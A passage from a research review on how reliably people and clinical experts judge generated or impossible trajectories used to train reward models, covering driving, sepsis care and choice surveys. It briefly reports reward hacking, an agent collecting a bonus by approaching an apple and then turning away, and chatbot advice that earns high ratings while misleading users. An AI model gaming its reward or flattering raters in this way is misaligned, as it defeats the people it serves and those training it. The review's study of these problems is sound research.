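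Three algorithms that learned only from ordinary labelled examples outperformed the one that used queries. The researchers suggested that finding the boundary was beyond human competence. *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* objects that searching for a boundary is unintuitive and that other kinds of query would suit people better. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether people can label a single ambiguous image. Its main comparison was also between trained classifiers, and people's poor answers were the explanation given for the result.

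*Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) describes a question about an image that fuses a 3 and a 5 as wasted, because no label fits. Forcing someone to guess a label would be worse than wasting the question.

Angluin and colleagues proposed letting people answer "I don't know" when they can't classify an image. In one version of their proposal, the final classifier is allowed to give such an image either label, because the machine's answer doesn't matter if a person can't classify the image. This argument is weaker for trajectories, because a real car will eventually reach the edge of the road and need a policy for it, even if a blurred clip of that situation is hard to judge.

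Another proposal is to ask only about inputs that resemble real ones. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) studies queries that change at most q bits of a real example, in the hope that people will find them natural. For one restricted class of functions, changing a single bit already helps. For several standard classes, queries that change up to n^0.99 of an example's n bits, or about 933 out of 1,000, give no useful advantage over ordinary examples. These are worst-case results about strings of bits, but they suggest that keeping queries realistic can make them much less useful. Reddy and colleagues control the same trade-off with λ in ReQueST.

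### Drawing rewards for generated clips

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with people as labellers, whereas Reddy and colleagues had used programs. The agent's task is to eat three apples in a simulated 3D arena. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In some versions the agent can fall off the edge of the arena, and in others it must avoid touching two red blocks.

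Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, and the researchers fitted a dynamics model to about 15,000 of the resulting trajectories. The model generated 50-step clips, each less than a second of play, at 96 by 72 pixels. One contractor spent eight hours judging 500 clips of random behaviour. In a second round, one contractor spent two hours judging 200 clips that an optimizer had built for high or low predicted reward.

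The contractors did not compare clips. They used the mouse to draw a curve for each one, called a *reward sketch*, whose height shows how well the agent is doing at each moment. Their instructions specified the heights:

| What the clip shows | Height of the curve |
|---|---|
| No apple in view | 0 |
| An apple far away | 2.5 |
| An apple close by | 5 |
| An apple closer still | 7.5 |
| An apple very close | 10 |
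| The edge or a red block too close | −10 |
| A picture too blurred to make out | 0 |
| An apple that vanishes as the agent approaches | 0 from that moment |
| An apple that reappears when the agent backs away | As for a new apple |

The last three rows deal with faults in the dynamics model. Apples flickered in and out of existence, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. The instructions were, in effect, to score what is shown. A contractor who reasoned that apples don't vanish by themselves, and drew the curve as if the apple were still there, would have broken the instructions. This rule settles how to interpret an impossible step, but it means the curves reflect the researchers' rule rather than the contractor's own preferences.

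Scoring vanished apples this way could also mislead the agent. An agent rewarded only for being near apples would walk up to one and stay there, so the researchers added a bonus for eating. The agent received 100 points whenever the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 (the maximum is 1) and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. This happens when the agent eats an apple, but also when a modelling error makes an apple disappear just after the agent gets close. An agent that plans inside the learned model could therefore choose a path because of such an error. Rahtz and colleagues observed a related problem, in which the agent collected the bonus by approaching an apple and then turning sharply away.

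The agent still learned to eat two of the three apples on average in the arena with the edge, while an agent acting at random ate one. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true rewards, ate all three but fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and most of those falls were by contractors exploring it. People's judgments of imperfect generated clips can evidently be good enough to train a useful agent.

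The quality of the judgments is harder to establish. Rahtz and colleagues report that the heights varied from sketch to sketch. They attribute this partly to how diligent the contractors were, but mostly to the difficulty of judging distances consistently, which the poor picture quality made worse. They did not have anyone sketch recorded clips, so they couldn't measure how much the picture quality contributed. They also list one contractor for each round, so they had no measure of agreement between contractors.

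The researchers also cleaned the data by training a small reward model on the sketches, correcting any errors in the ones it fitted worst, and repeating this until they found no more problems. This is sensible for preparing training data, but it removes mistakes that should be counted when measuring reliability.

Unstable heights would not necessarily make comparisons unstable, since Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them.

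An agent's poor performance does not prove that its labels were poor, since even perfect labels cannot make up for a lack of relevant examples. When contractors marked moments as good, unsafe or neutral instead of drawing curves, the resulting agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Rahtz and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of examples, since only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten.

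### A comparison method that no person tested

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, used pairs of generated trajectories. Their method learned to solve a small maze every time after 30 training runs and 60 comparisons, while a method without a dynamics model needed 200 runs and as many comparisons. Their method also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip.

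Liu and colleagues describe learning from users' preferences, but a program that never made mistakes answered every query. They list this as a limitation and leave a user study to future work. The program skipped pairs with nearly equal returns, to imitate the trouble people have choosing between them. Like the "easy" questions of Bıyık and colleagues, this does not account for clips that make no sense to a person.

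### Driving inside a learned simulator

*Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, a 2026 conference paper by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, is the study closest to this report's question. In its method, DROPJ, a person drives inside a learned dynamics model, and human labellers then compare clips from those drives. A program that knows the true reward of a racing game can't replace the labellers, because it works from the game's internal state, such as which parts of the track the car has visited. The learned model generates only images and summaries of them, so that reward function can't be applied to its clips.

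The procedure for the main experiment was as follows:

1. The researchers recorded 600 drives in the racing game and trained a dynamics model on them.
2. A user drove ten episodes of about 30 seconds each inside the model, sometimes leaving the road on purpose.
3. The program cut these drives into clips of 20 steps and paired them at random, producing 500 questions.
4. For each pair, the labeller marked each clip as safe or unsafe. If both were safe, the labeller chose the better one or called them equal. The labeller could also skip the pair.
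5. A reward model learned from the answers, and the finished agent used it to plan its driving in the real game.

The reason behind an answer affects how strongly the reward model learns from it. If only one clip is unsafe, the safe one gets a label of 1. The penalty then keeps shrinking as the predicted probability approaches 100%, so training keeps widening the gap between the two returns. If both clips are safe, the preferred one gets 0.75, and the penalty is smallest when the model predicts 75%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1.

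Adding these reasons made the agent more careful. It almost never left the road, whereas with plain comparisons it spent 6.3% of its steps on the grass or the kerb. But its average return fell from 2,423 to 2,097. Labellers took about 7.9 seconds to answer a question with reasons and 7.1 to 7.4 seconds to make a plain comparison.

Unlike Rahtz and colleagues, Kazantzidis and colleagues also examined the answers. A second labeller, with the same experience as the first, judged all the pairs used for DROPJ. Excluding pairs that either labeller skipped, the two disagreed on 2% of the *critical* pairs, in which at least one clip was unsafe, and on 23% of the rest. Most disagreements concerned clips that were ambiguous, such as one showing a car at the border between road and grass, or that contained *hallucinations*, meaning things the dynamics model had made up.

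The low figure for critical pairs mainly shows that two people can agree on whether a car is on the grass. The 23% disagreement rate is more informative about preferences. Two people who had to choose one clip would disagree that often if each picked the better clip about 87% of the time. Labellers could also call a pair equal, so the 87% is only approximate.

It also means that an answer about two safe clips had a 77% chance of matching the other labeller's. The method assigns such answers a label of 0.75, which gives them about the right amount of confidence. The researchers chose that number as a reasonable weight before they had a second labeller.

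Labellers were told to skip hallucinations and ambiguous clips, so the published disagreement rates cover only pairs that both people felt able to judge, and probably leave out many of the strangest clips. If, for example, at least one labeller skipped 20 of every 100 pairs, and the two labellers' choices on those pairs would have matched only half the time, disagreement over all the pairs would rise from 2% to about 12% for critical pairs and from 23% to about 28% for the others.

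Hallucinated clips caused many of the disagreements, which suggests that they are harder to judge. Confirming this would require knowing how common they were among the pairs the labellers agreed on. The category also mixes infeasible clips with ones that are merely hard to read, such as those with a blurred kerb.

In a harder version of the game with obstacles, the labellers disfavoured clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle, even if it didn't hit anything before the clip ended. This resembles Knox and colleagues' example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. The labellers presumably predicted what would happen next, at least in clips that looked normal enough to allow a prediction.

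### Why the agent's score is a poor measure of the answers

The agent trained on the second labeller's answers did about as well as the first agent. It averaged a return of 2,086 and spent no time on the grass. Kazantzidis and colleagues take this as a sign that their method is robust. It also means that nobody could have discovered the 23% disagreement by looking at the agents.

They tested robustness more directly by corrupting answers at random. The agent trained with reasons lost some performance when 60% of the answers about non-critical pairs were corrupted, but it still stayed almost entirely off the grass. Wrong answers about critical pairs did far more damage. All the methods eventually failed as these errors increased, although DROPJ withstood them to some extent up to a rate of 10%.

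An agent can therefore succeed even when people answer most of the questions very unreliably, provided they get a few important ones right. This is reassuring for training a racing car, but less so for treating sepsis, where both courses in a comparison may be safe enough to consider and the algorithm needs to learn how to choose between them.

Another experiment varied the quality of the dynamics model by training it on 25 or 10 recorded drives instead of 600. The researchers then generated new drives in each model and collected new answers about them. With 25 recordings the agents did somewhat worse but still drove reasonably well, and with 10 they failed. This experiment comes closest to testing how people cope with less realistic clips, but it can't separate the effect of worse answers from the effect of worse planning. The agent also uses the dynamics model to plan, so it would drive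 badly with a poor model even if every answer were right. Researchers could separate the two effects by combining the answers collected in the poor model with planning in the good one.

### Noticing an error and being swayed by it

If labellers can skip clips that look wrong, the result depends on which errors they notice. Two studies of computer animation measured this. In *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, Reitsma and Pollard (2003) added errors to recordings of people jumping and asked viewers to detect them. Viewers noticed errors in horizontal speed more easily than errors in vertical speed, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. In *Evaluating the Visual Fidelity of Physically Based Animations*, O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues (2003) distorted simple collisions between two objects. Viewers accepted distortions below certain thresholds, and they accepted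 some impossible collisions more readily than others. For example, they accepted objects that left a collision too fast more readily than objects that left it too slowly.

Whether people notice an impossible movement thus depends on its direction as well as its size. Both studies measured the viewers' answers themselves. Neither asked which of two courses of events was better, and noticing an error is different from letting it affect a preference, as these invented cases from a driving clip show:

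| | The preference stays the same | The preference changes |
|---|---|---|
| The labeller notices the error | A tree flickers, but the labeller still prefers the car that stays on the road | A car jumps sideways, and the labeller marks it down |
| The labeller does not notice the error | A shadow points the wrong way | A car accelerates slightly faster than its engine allows, gets further and wins the comparison |

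The case at the bottom right may cause the most trouble for an algorithm. The labeller sees nothing wrong and has no reason to skip the pair, so their answer rewards a result no real car can achieve.

Asking people "Does anything in this clip look impossible?" measures whether they notice an error. To measure how that error affects their preferences, researchers could add it first to one clip of a pair and then to the other. Suppose the better clip scores g points higher, and labellers take b points off any clip that contains the error. In the Bradley-Terry model, they choose the better clip with probability σ(g − b) when it contains the error and σ(g + b) when the other clip does. With g = 1 and b = 0.5, these probabilities are 62% and 82%. Researchers can recover b by converting the two observed shares back into score gaps, here 0.5 and 1.5, and halving the difference.

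This works without knowing g in advance, but only if the error changes nothing else about the clip. A flicker or a small jump might meet that condition, but a car passing through a wall does not, because removing the error would also change the car's route. The result for b also doesn't show whether someone noticed the errors, since a person with b = 0 may have missed them all or seen them all and ignored them.

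Participants in a detection study are looking for errors, while labellers are thinking about which car drives better. Detection rates from these studies may therefore overstate how many errors labellers notice.

### Showing people simulated consequences

The studies above asked people to judge imagined events, but *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, 2025) uses such events as additional information for the people giving ratings. The method addresses a weakness in how people rate chatbots that give advice. If a shopping assistant assures a customer that a printer will work with an old laptop, the customer may rate the conversation highly and only discover at home that the printer doesn't work with the laptop. In RLHS, the evaluator sees a simulation of what happens later before giving a rating.

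The method was tested in experiments with people and on three tasks in which a chatbot acts as a consultant. It made the advice significantly more useful to users than training on immediate ratings did, while their satisfaction stayed high.

This supports the idea that imagined outcomes can improve people's judgments. People who rate a conversation immediately have to predict its consequences, and a simulation can replace a poor prediction with a better one. The same could apply to trajectories. A longer clip of the car near the brick wall would show the crash, so labellers would not have to guess whether it was coming.

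However, the evidence covers a narrow range of cases. A printer failing to work is an ordinary event that the evaluator can easily understand. The main results are also about how useful the trained chatbot was and how satisfied its users were, so they don't show whether evaluators would repeat their ratings or agree with each other.

Hindsight also makes the rating depend on the simulator. If the printer works when the simulated customer gets home but wouldn't in reality, the evaluator will reward the bad advice more confidently than without hindsight. Oberst and Sontag's model, which discharged patients with dangerously low glucose, would have given physicians this kind of false reassurance. Two days of intensive care would be a long process with many stages, which *RLHS* lists as a limitation because a simple simulation may miss how causes and effects are connected over time.

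### The comparison that is still missing

None of the reward-learning studies asked the same people to judge recorded and generated clips of similar difficulty, which would be the most direct test of how much less reliable judgments are when a trajectory never happened. None separated clips that were merely unrecorded from clips that broke the rules of the game. None showed the same person the same pair twice, so the 23% disagreement between the two drivers could have come from different tastes or from guessing.

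The time a study would take does not explain the gap in the research. In the racing game, at 7.9 seconds per answer, one labeller could judge 200 recorded and 200 generated pairs twice each in about an hour and three-quarters. If about 77% of the repeated answers matched, the study would measure the difference in that person's consistency between recorded and generated clips to within about 8 percentage points. Conclusions about people in general would require a larger group, since the published agreement rates come from two labellers.

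Comparing trajectories is also easier in racing than in most domains. Almost everyone can recognize a car on the grass and agrees that it is bad. Labellers can recognize an impossible movement from years of watching real cars, and they don't need to weigh one serious harm against another.

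## What research on hypothetical choices adds

Economists and health researchers have for decades asked people to choose between products and services that do not exist, and have sometimes compared the answers with what people actually did. Their surveys describe a vaccine or a nature reserve in a few lines, so the results apply only partly to trajectories.

### Choices without consequences

People often say they would pay more for something than they actually pay when the money is real. Economists call such differences between stated and real choices *hypothetical bias*, and usually measure it by dividing the stated amount by the amount paid.

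*What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3 on average. A few extreme results can raise such an average a lot. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 83 comparisons, in which the ratio of hypothetical to actual values had a mean of 2.6, a median of only 1.35 and a maximum of 25. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) covered a larger set of 87 studies and found a mean of 2.11 and a median of 1.41. A typical overstatement is therefore about 35 to 40%.

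Preference queries about trajectories don't ask for amounts, so bias in how people trade one attribute against another matters more than bias in how much they say they would pay. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 57 studies that compared hypothetical choices with real or more realistic ones. Many found bias in the total amount people would pay, or in how often they would buy anything, but not in these trade-offs. The bias was often negligible in health and substantial in transport and consumer research.

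A learned policy depends on these trade-offs. Suppose hypothetical answers doubled both numbers in the crude reward function for septic shock, the point for normal pressure and the half-point penalty for norepinephrine. The returns of Course 1 and Course 2 would be 14 and 12 instead of 7 and 6. The formula would predict that 88% of physicians choose Course 1, up from 73%, but the best policy would stay the same. A bias in only one number could change the best policy. For example, if the penalty for a block on norepinephrine were more than one point and the point for normal pressure stayed the same, Course 2 would have the higher return.

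Economists who study hypothetical bias compare choices that have consequences with choices that have none. A physician's choice between two recorded hospital stays is already hypothetical in this sense, because her answer changes nothing for either patient. This research is therefore evidence about preference queries in general, and it can't show whether people answer differently when the trajectories are invented rather than recorded.

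Some of the remedies could still help. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies and found less bias when researchers told people that their answers could have real effects, warned them about hypothetical bias beforehand, or asked afterwards how certain they were. Researchers could tell physicians that their comparisons will train a system for treating patients, and ask how sure they are of each one. It is less clear whether the choice format itself reduces bias. Penn and Hu found that it did, as did Murphy and colleagues, but *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, which put the average bias at 21%, found more bias with indirect methods than with direct questions about price.

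### Predicting what people will do

A *discrete choice experiment* describes each option by a few attributes, such as cost, waiting time and risk of side effects. Each attribute has several possible levels, which the researchers vary from question to question. People usually answer about ten questions with two to five options each, and can often choose none of them. The researchers then estimate how much weight people give each attribute. With two options, the standard model is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of attributes in place of the return, so fitting it is much like fitting a simple reward model.

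Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, compared predictions from models of hypothetical choices with people's real decisions, such as whether to have a vaccination. The predictions were right for 75% of 844 choices. Combining six studies, they estimated that the models correctly predicted 88% of acceptances but only 34% of refusals. These figures imply that about three quarters of people accepted, so predicting that everyone would accept would have been about as accurate.

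Newer results are better. Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, combined ten studies and estimated the same two shares at 89% and 52%. The second figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 32% to 72%. The models were better at identifying people who accepted preventive care than people who accepted treatment.

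The main weakness of research on hypothetical choices is that it predicts people will accept something they go on to decline. This matters less for trajectories, because a labeller who compares two courses of treatment isn't deciding whether to have treatment at all. The trade-offs people make between features of the options matter more, but none of the 14 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed checked these against real behaviour. There is also little evidence about experts. Seven of the eight studies that Quaife and colleagues reviewed predicted patients' choices, and one predicted how health professionals appraised new medicines.

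### Giving the same answer again

Repeated questions in these surveys give some idea of how consistently people would compare trajectories. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, respondents chose between two care programmes or neither, and 57.9% of answers matched when a question was repeated. At least 45% would have matched even if the answers were unrelated, because few people chose "neither", so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was at most about 0.24.

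People were more consistent in two experiments that repeated choices between gambles, even though the researchers had adjusted the options until each person was close to indifferent. People made the same choice again 70.8% of the time in *Experience and rationality under risk* and 76% of the time in *Ambiguity preferences for health*, where the gambles were about imagined health outcomes. *Experience and rationality under risk* notes that reversal rates of up to a third are common. It would therefore be normal for people to repeat about 70% of their choices between close pairs of generated courses.

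The amounts people say they would pay seem to be less stable than their choices, just as scores were less stable than choices for Christiano and colleagues. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer twice when asked whether they would have a test. Only 25 of 43 chose the same payment band again, and 14 of 42 named the same sum. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because most people wanted the test, so their two answers were likely to match by chance.

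People can also rank some imagined outcomes more consistently than others in the same set. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, 21 people in Lebanon ranked descriptions of health states twice, three to four weeks apart. All of them put the best state first both times, but six changed their minds about which state was the worst. Labellers might similarly struggle to rank two disasters. That would do little harm if the algorithm only had to learn to avoid both, but it would matter if every available treatment risked one or the other.

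Trajectories may produce lower figures than these because they contain much more information. Only five of the 14 studies reviewed by Zhang and colleagues used more than five attributes. A sepsis trajectory in the format of Tan and colleagues can have 18 blocks with 48 variables each, or 864 values. The OECD's *Discrete choice experiments*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns that people can handle only so much information when deciding, and that they may make errors or use simple rules to find an option that is good enough. A physician who looks at different parts of a long chart each time could change her answer without changing her preferences.

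### Combinations that do not occur together

Some surveys include options that no one could buy, such as a laptop with the fastest processor at a very low price. These *implausible profiles*, which researchers use for a statistical reason, are the closest parallel to infeasible trajectories.

Suppose every car on sale is either powerful and thirsty or weak and economical. A buyer chooses the economical car 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1. She might value economy at 1 point and power at nothing, or economy at 5 points and power at 4. More choices between the same two types of car would never settle which is true. Adding a car that is both powerful and economical would:

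| Choice | Economy worth 1, power worth 0 | Economy worth 5, power worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, economical car over powerful, thirsty car | 73% | 73% |
| Powerful, economical car over powerful, thirsty car | 73% | 99% |

An *orthogonal design* varies the attributes independently, so it can include cars like this even if no one could build them. The generated paths in Pace and colleagues' toy example served a similar purpose.

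The usual objection to implausible options is that people won't take them seriously or will suspect a catch. *Using discrete choice experiments to measure preferences* recommends deciding which combinations are feasible before writing the questions and leaving out the implausible ones, such as a diagnostic service that is free, always open and next door to everyone. It also recommends leaving out options that are better than the alternative in every respect, because choosing them involves no trade-off. Implausible options often have this problem too, since many are implausible because they are too good.

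Vetschera, Weitzl and Wolfsteiner (2014), in *Implausible alternatives in eliciting multi-attribute value functions*, tested whether implausible options make people's answers worse. Participants judged shops that differed in distance, price, quality and size. One group received a plausible set of shops and the other a set that included implausible ones. The researchers expected the second group to be less consistent, but found the opposite:

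| Check | Result with implausible shops |
|---|---|
| Preferring a shop that was worse overall, with nothing to make up for it | 9.0% violations, against 17.9% with plausible shops |
| Consistency with preferences within one attribute, such as a lower price | Better |
| Consistency with the trade-offs between attributes that people had stated | No effect found |

The implausible shops may have been easier to rank, so the result doesn't show that people understand implausible options better. When attributes vary independently, some shops are good at nearly everything and others bad at nearly everything. If the violations are treated as errors in pairwise choices, the Bradley-Terry formula can account for the whole difference with a typical gap of 2.3 between the implausible shops and 1.5 between the plausible ones. A fair test, whether of shops or trajectories, would need plausible and implausible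 pairs that are equally hard to compare.

The result for trade-offs is more relevant to a reward model, which has to learn how much each thing matters. Implausible shops did not detectably distort these trade-offs, which is mildly encouraging, but this is a single study of an everyday choice and it may have missed an effect. Earlier marketing studies tested whether models fitted to answers about implausible products could predict people's later choices, which is like testing a reward model on feasible trajectories. Vetschera and colleagues considered the evidence from those studies limited.

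### From profiles to trajectories

A shop that is close, cheap and excellent is implausible because it might soon go out of business. But it could exist, unlike a car that passes through a wall, and people can easily imagine shopping there. The nearest equivalent in intensive care is a patient who recovers within hours on very little treatment. The shop study therefore offers some support for asking about improbably good results, but hardly any for asking about a patient who recovers after dying.

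A survey also presents all its attributes at once, as facts, with no explanation of how they came about. A low price beside a high quality rating may be surprising, but the respondent can still read both. In an infeasible trajectory, the contradiction is between one moment and the next, and a physician who notices it may stop trusting the other readings too.

Researchers could avoid some of this by summarising trajectories as profiles. Course 1 would become "2.1 litres of fluid, 32 hours of norepinephrine, low pressure until hour 8", and Course 2 "5.1 litres, 24 hours, low pressure until hour 16". Physicians could compare these as quickly as any survey options, and the evidence from choice experiments would apply more directly. But a summary leaves out much of the timing, which may be what the physician cares about. It could also hide an impossible step. If it gave only the final lactate,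 a fall to normal within ten minutes would look like an ordinary recovery.

Screening out impossible cases is also much harder for trajectories. For *Public Valuation of Direct Restorations*, a survey about dental fillings, researchers considered 8,192 combinations of attributes and judged none totally implausible. For sepsis, 25 possible treatments in each of twelve blocks give about 60 million billion treatment sequences, and each can lead to many different courses. No panel of experts could check them all in advance, so an algorithm has to exclude the impossible ones with general rules or a learned dynamics model, which may itself be wrong.

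## What studies with domain experts have found

Domain experts might judge impossible trajectories better than lay people do, because they know what each state implies and can fill in what is missing. Or they might judge them worse, because they would notice, and be unable to ignore, violations that lay people miss. A physician, unlike most people without medical training, knows both what a lactate of 2 mmol/L means for a patient in septic shock and that lactate doesn't fall from 4.5 to 2 in ten minutes.

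| What researchers could measure | If experts fill in what is missing | If experts cannot set violations aside |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of one final state, reached by a possible and by an impossible route | The same | Lower after the impossible route |
| Repeated answers about pairs with one impossible course, compared with equally close possible pairs | Match about as often | Match less often, or match very often because the expert always rejects the impossible course |
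| Lay people's answers to the same pairs | Less consistent than experts' answers | Less affected by the violation than experts' answers |

Each expectation could be right for a different kind of error. A physician might have no trouble with a trajectory that is missing a reading but be unable to accept one in which a dead patient recovers.

A limited search found no study that asked experts for preferences between trajectories and varied whether those trajectories were possible. The indirect evidence comes from medicine, where experts get slow and incomplete feedback. A physician may wait hours to see a drug's effect and never learns what another drug would have done, whereas a driver sees the effect of braking within seconds. Results for physicians may therefore not hold for drivers, pilots or robot operators.

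### Simulated courses beside the medical record

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) reviewed simulated patients the way a clinician would. They rebuilt the AI Clinician sepsis system using records of 20,090 intensive care stays. Their dynamics model sorted patients' readings into 750 states and estimated how patients move between them in four-hour blocks. They then looked for real patients whose simulated results seemed suspicious. They ran the learned policy five times from each patient's state and compared the simulated courses with the vital signs and clinical notes from the actual stay.

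The first patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Physicians most often gave patients in her state no blood-pressure drugs and 30 mL of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep a drip open. The learned policy recommended 848 mL and a blood-pressure drug. In most of the simulated courses she left intensive care while still on such drugs, and in two she left within four hours of receiving them. Physicians would normally wean a patient off these drugs and watch her before discharge. Her simulated blood pressure also barely changed after the first dose, although a real dose takes effect within half an hour.

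The second patient had collapsed and turned out to have advanced lung cancer, from which he later died. In all five simulated courses, he was alive after 90 days. The reviewers did not find this credible, because fluids and blood-pressure drugs do not treat a tumour. They needed the notes to recognise the problem, because the model's states contained too little about underlying disease. A physician who saw only the simulated readings might have mistaken his survival for an ordinary recovery.

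Ji and colleagues checked whether the first patient's strange discharge was typical. Among simulated courses that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended with the patient on blood-pressure drugs, compared with 4.9% of the recorded ones. If an algorithm drew random pairs of these simulated courses for a physician to compare, about 78% of the pairs would contain at least one course with this error. In about half of all pairs, exactly one course would have the error, so a physician who disliked it could choose the other course every time.

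Some of these discharges may be less strange than they look. The records give only the highest dose in each four-hour block, so a patient could have come off the drug early in the last block and left safely at the end. The data processing also contributed to the odd discharges. It cut long stays off after 20 blocks and recorded the patient's eventual survival or death at that point, as if the stay had ended there. The model therefore overestimated the chance that any stay would end in the next four hours.

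The unusual dose had a different cause. Only six patients in the first patient's state had received it, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 survived. If the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time, so their survival is very little evidence for the larger dose.

These objections are about the dynamics model rather than which treatment is better, and a researcher who hears them can repair the model. But a preference query only lets the physician choose a course of treatment or skip the pair. If she rejects every course in which a patient is discharged on blood-pressure drugs, the algorithm may learn that the drugs or early discharge are bad, when in fact the simulation is wrong.

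The review shows that clinical knowledge can expose impossible or implausible steps, which the second expectation requires. It can't show how often physicians would notice them in practice, because Ji and colleagues chose the cases because they were odd and presented two in detail. They describe their main aim as qualitative and did not measure preferences or agreement between reviewers.

Experts may also fail to recognize invented records. In *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026), one licensed expert tried to tell 50 generated patient records from 50 real ones and was right 45% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Each record listed diagnoses, procedures and medications. Unlike the courses that Ji and colleagues reviewed, the records didn't show how readings changed from hour to hour, so there were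 no impossible changes for the expert to catch.

### Predicting the result of a treatment nobody gave

Before a hospital adopts a new treatment policy, it wants to know how patients would fare under it. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from the records of patients whom physicians treated under a different policy. The estimate is poor if few of those patients received the treatments the new policy would choose.

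*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) proposes asking experts to estimate outcomes that are missing from the recorded data. For example, a physician looks at a patient's record and estimates how things would have gone under a treatment the patient did not receive. Tang and Wiens call this estimate a *counterfactual annotation*, although a strict counterfactual would hold the patient's chance events fixed and this estimate need not. The estimate is a prediction rather than a preference, so it can be right or wrong.

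Adding the annotations as extra patients gives a wrong answer even when every annotation is correct. In an example by Tang and Wiens, half of cases are of a kind that always scores 1 and the rest always score 0, so every policy is worth 0.5. One correct annotation for a case of the first kind makes that kind look twice as common, which raises the estimate to 2/3. Their method avoids this by dividing each patient's weight between the recorded outcome and the annotations.

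The method still depends on the annotations being right on average. Suppose that 100 similar patients with septic shock received either more fluid or early norepinephrine, and that physicians underestimate how well norepinephrine works (all figures are invented):

| | More fluid | Early norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received it | 80 | 20 |
| True survival | 60% | 70% |
| Survival predicted in annotations | 60% | 55% |
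| Share of patients under the new policy | 10% | 90% |

Under current practice, 62% of patients survive. Under the new policy, 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 70 = 69% would.

In the simplest version of the method, each patient has a figure for each treatment, one recorded and one annotated, weighted by how often the new policy would give that treatment. For the 80 patients who received fluid, the norepinephrine figure is annotated, so the result is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 55 = 55.5%. For the other 20, the annotated fluid figure is correct, so the result is 69%. The average over all 100 patients is 58.2%, which makes the new policy look worse than current practice, although it would save seven more patients per hundred.

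Tang and Wiens give a general formula for this error. With equal weights, each treatment contributes

share under the new policy × (1 − share in the records) × annotation error

which here is 0.9 × 0.8 × (−15), or −10.8 percentage points. An underestimate of about 10 points would already be enough to reverse the comparison between the two policies.

Tang and Wiens tested their method in Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, where outcomes run from −1 to 1. The typical error in a policy's estimated value was 0.113 without annotations and 0.013 with correct ones. Adding a lot of random noise to the annotations made little difference.

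Errors about later treatment mattered more. When treatment continues over many steps, an annotation should predict the outcome if the new policy also made every later decision. Tang and Wiens consider such annotations difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from clinicians, who would have to imagine a whole sequence of treatments. Reddy and colleagues warned of the same problem with ReQueST. When the simulated annotations assumed that later decisions followed usual care instead of the new policy, the typical error was 0.070. Correcting the annotations with an approximate model of the dynamics reduced the error to 0.028.

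The number of annotations needed is another obstacle. The records that Tan and colleagues used have 25 possible treatments in each of up to 18 blocks, and covering every alternative could take 11 million annotations. Tang and Wiens suggest collecting some annotations and using a model to estimate the rest.

### Using annotations that may be wrong

In *CANDOR*, Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) use biased annotations without biasing the final estimate. They fit a model of the outcomes partly to the annotations, then correct it with real outcomes. In the norepinephrine example, a model fitted to the 20 recorded outcomes and the 80 annotations together predicts 58% survival for norepinephrine, so the first estimate for the new policy is again 58.2%.

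The correction uses a separate set of records with the same proportions. In these records, the patients who received norepinephrine did 12 points better than the model predicted. They make up 20% of the records, and each counts 4.5 times because the new policy uses norepinephrine 4.5 times as often. The correction is 0.2 × 4.5 × 12 = 10.8 points, which brings the estimate back to 69%. Because a few patients now count heavily, the estimate depends more on chance.

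This works only if some real patients received the treatment and researchers know how likely physicians were to give it. If a course of treatment is impossible, researchers have no real outcomes to check for a biased answer. Preference queries also require experts to judge which course is better, and researchers cannot determine that from a record of what happened.

Even with this correction, biased annotations can make the estimate less precise. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate how many are worth buying. If each annotation in the norepinephrine example varies as much as a single patient's outcome, their formulas give these results:

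- If physicians underestimate survival by up to about 7 points, every extra annotation helps.
- If they underestimate it by 15 points, about six annotations are best, and annotating all 80 patients is worse than annotating none.

To use the method, researchers first need a pilot study that estimates each source's bias and variability. For physicians, these are the unknown quantities, because none of the main experiments on this approach used their annotations:

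| Study | Task | Source of the annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and Wiens | Abstract problems and a sepsis simulator | Simulation |
| Mandyam and colleagues, *CANDOR* | Simulated exercise prompts and sepsis care | True rewards, with added errors |
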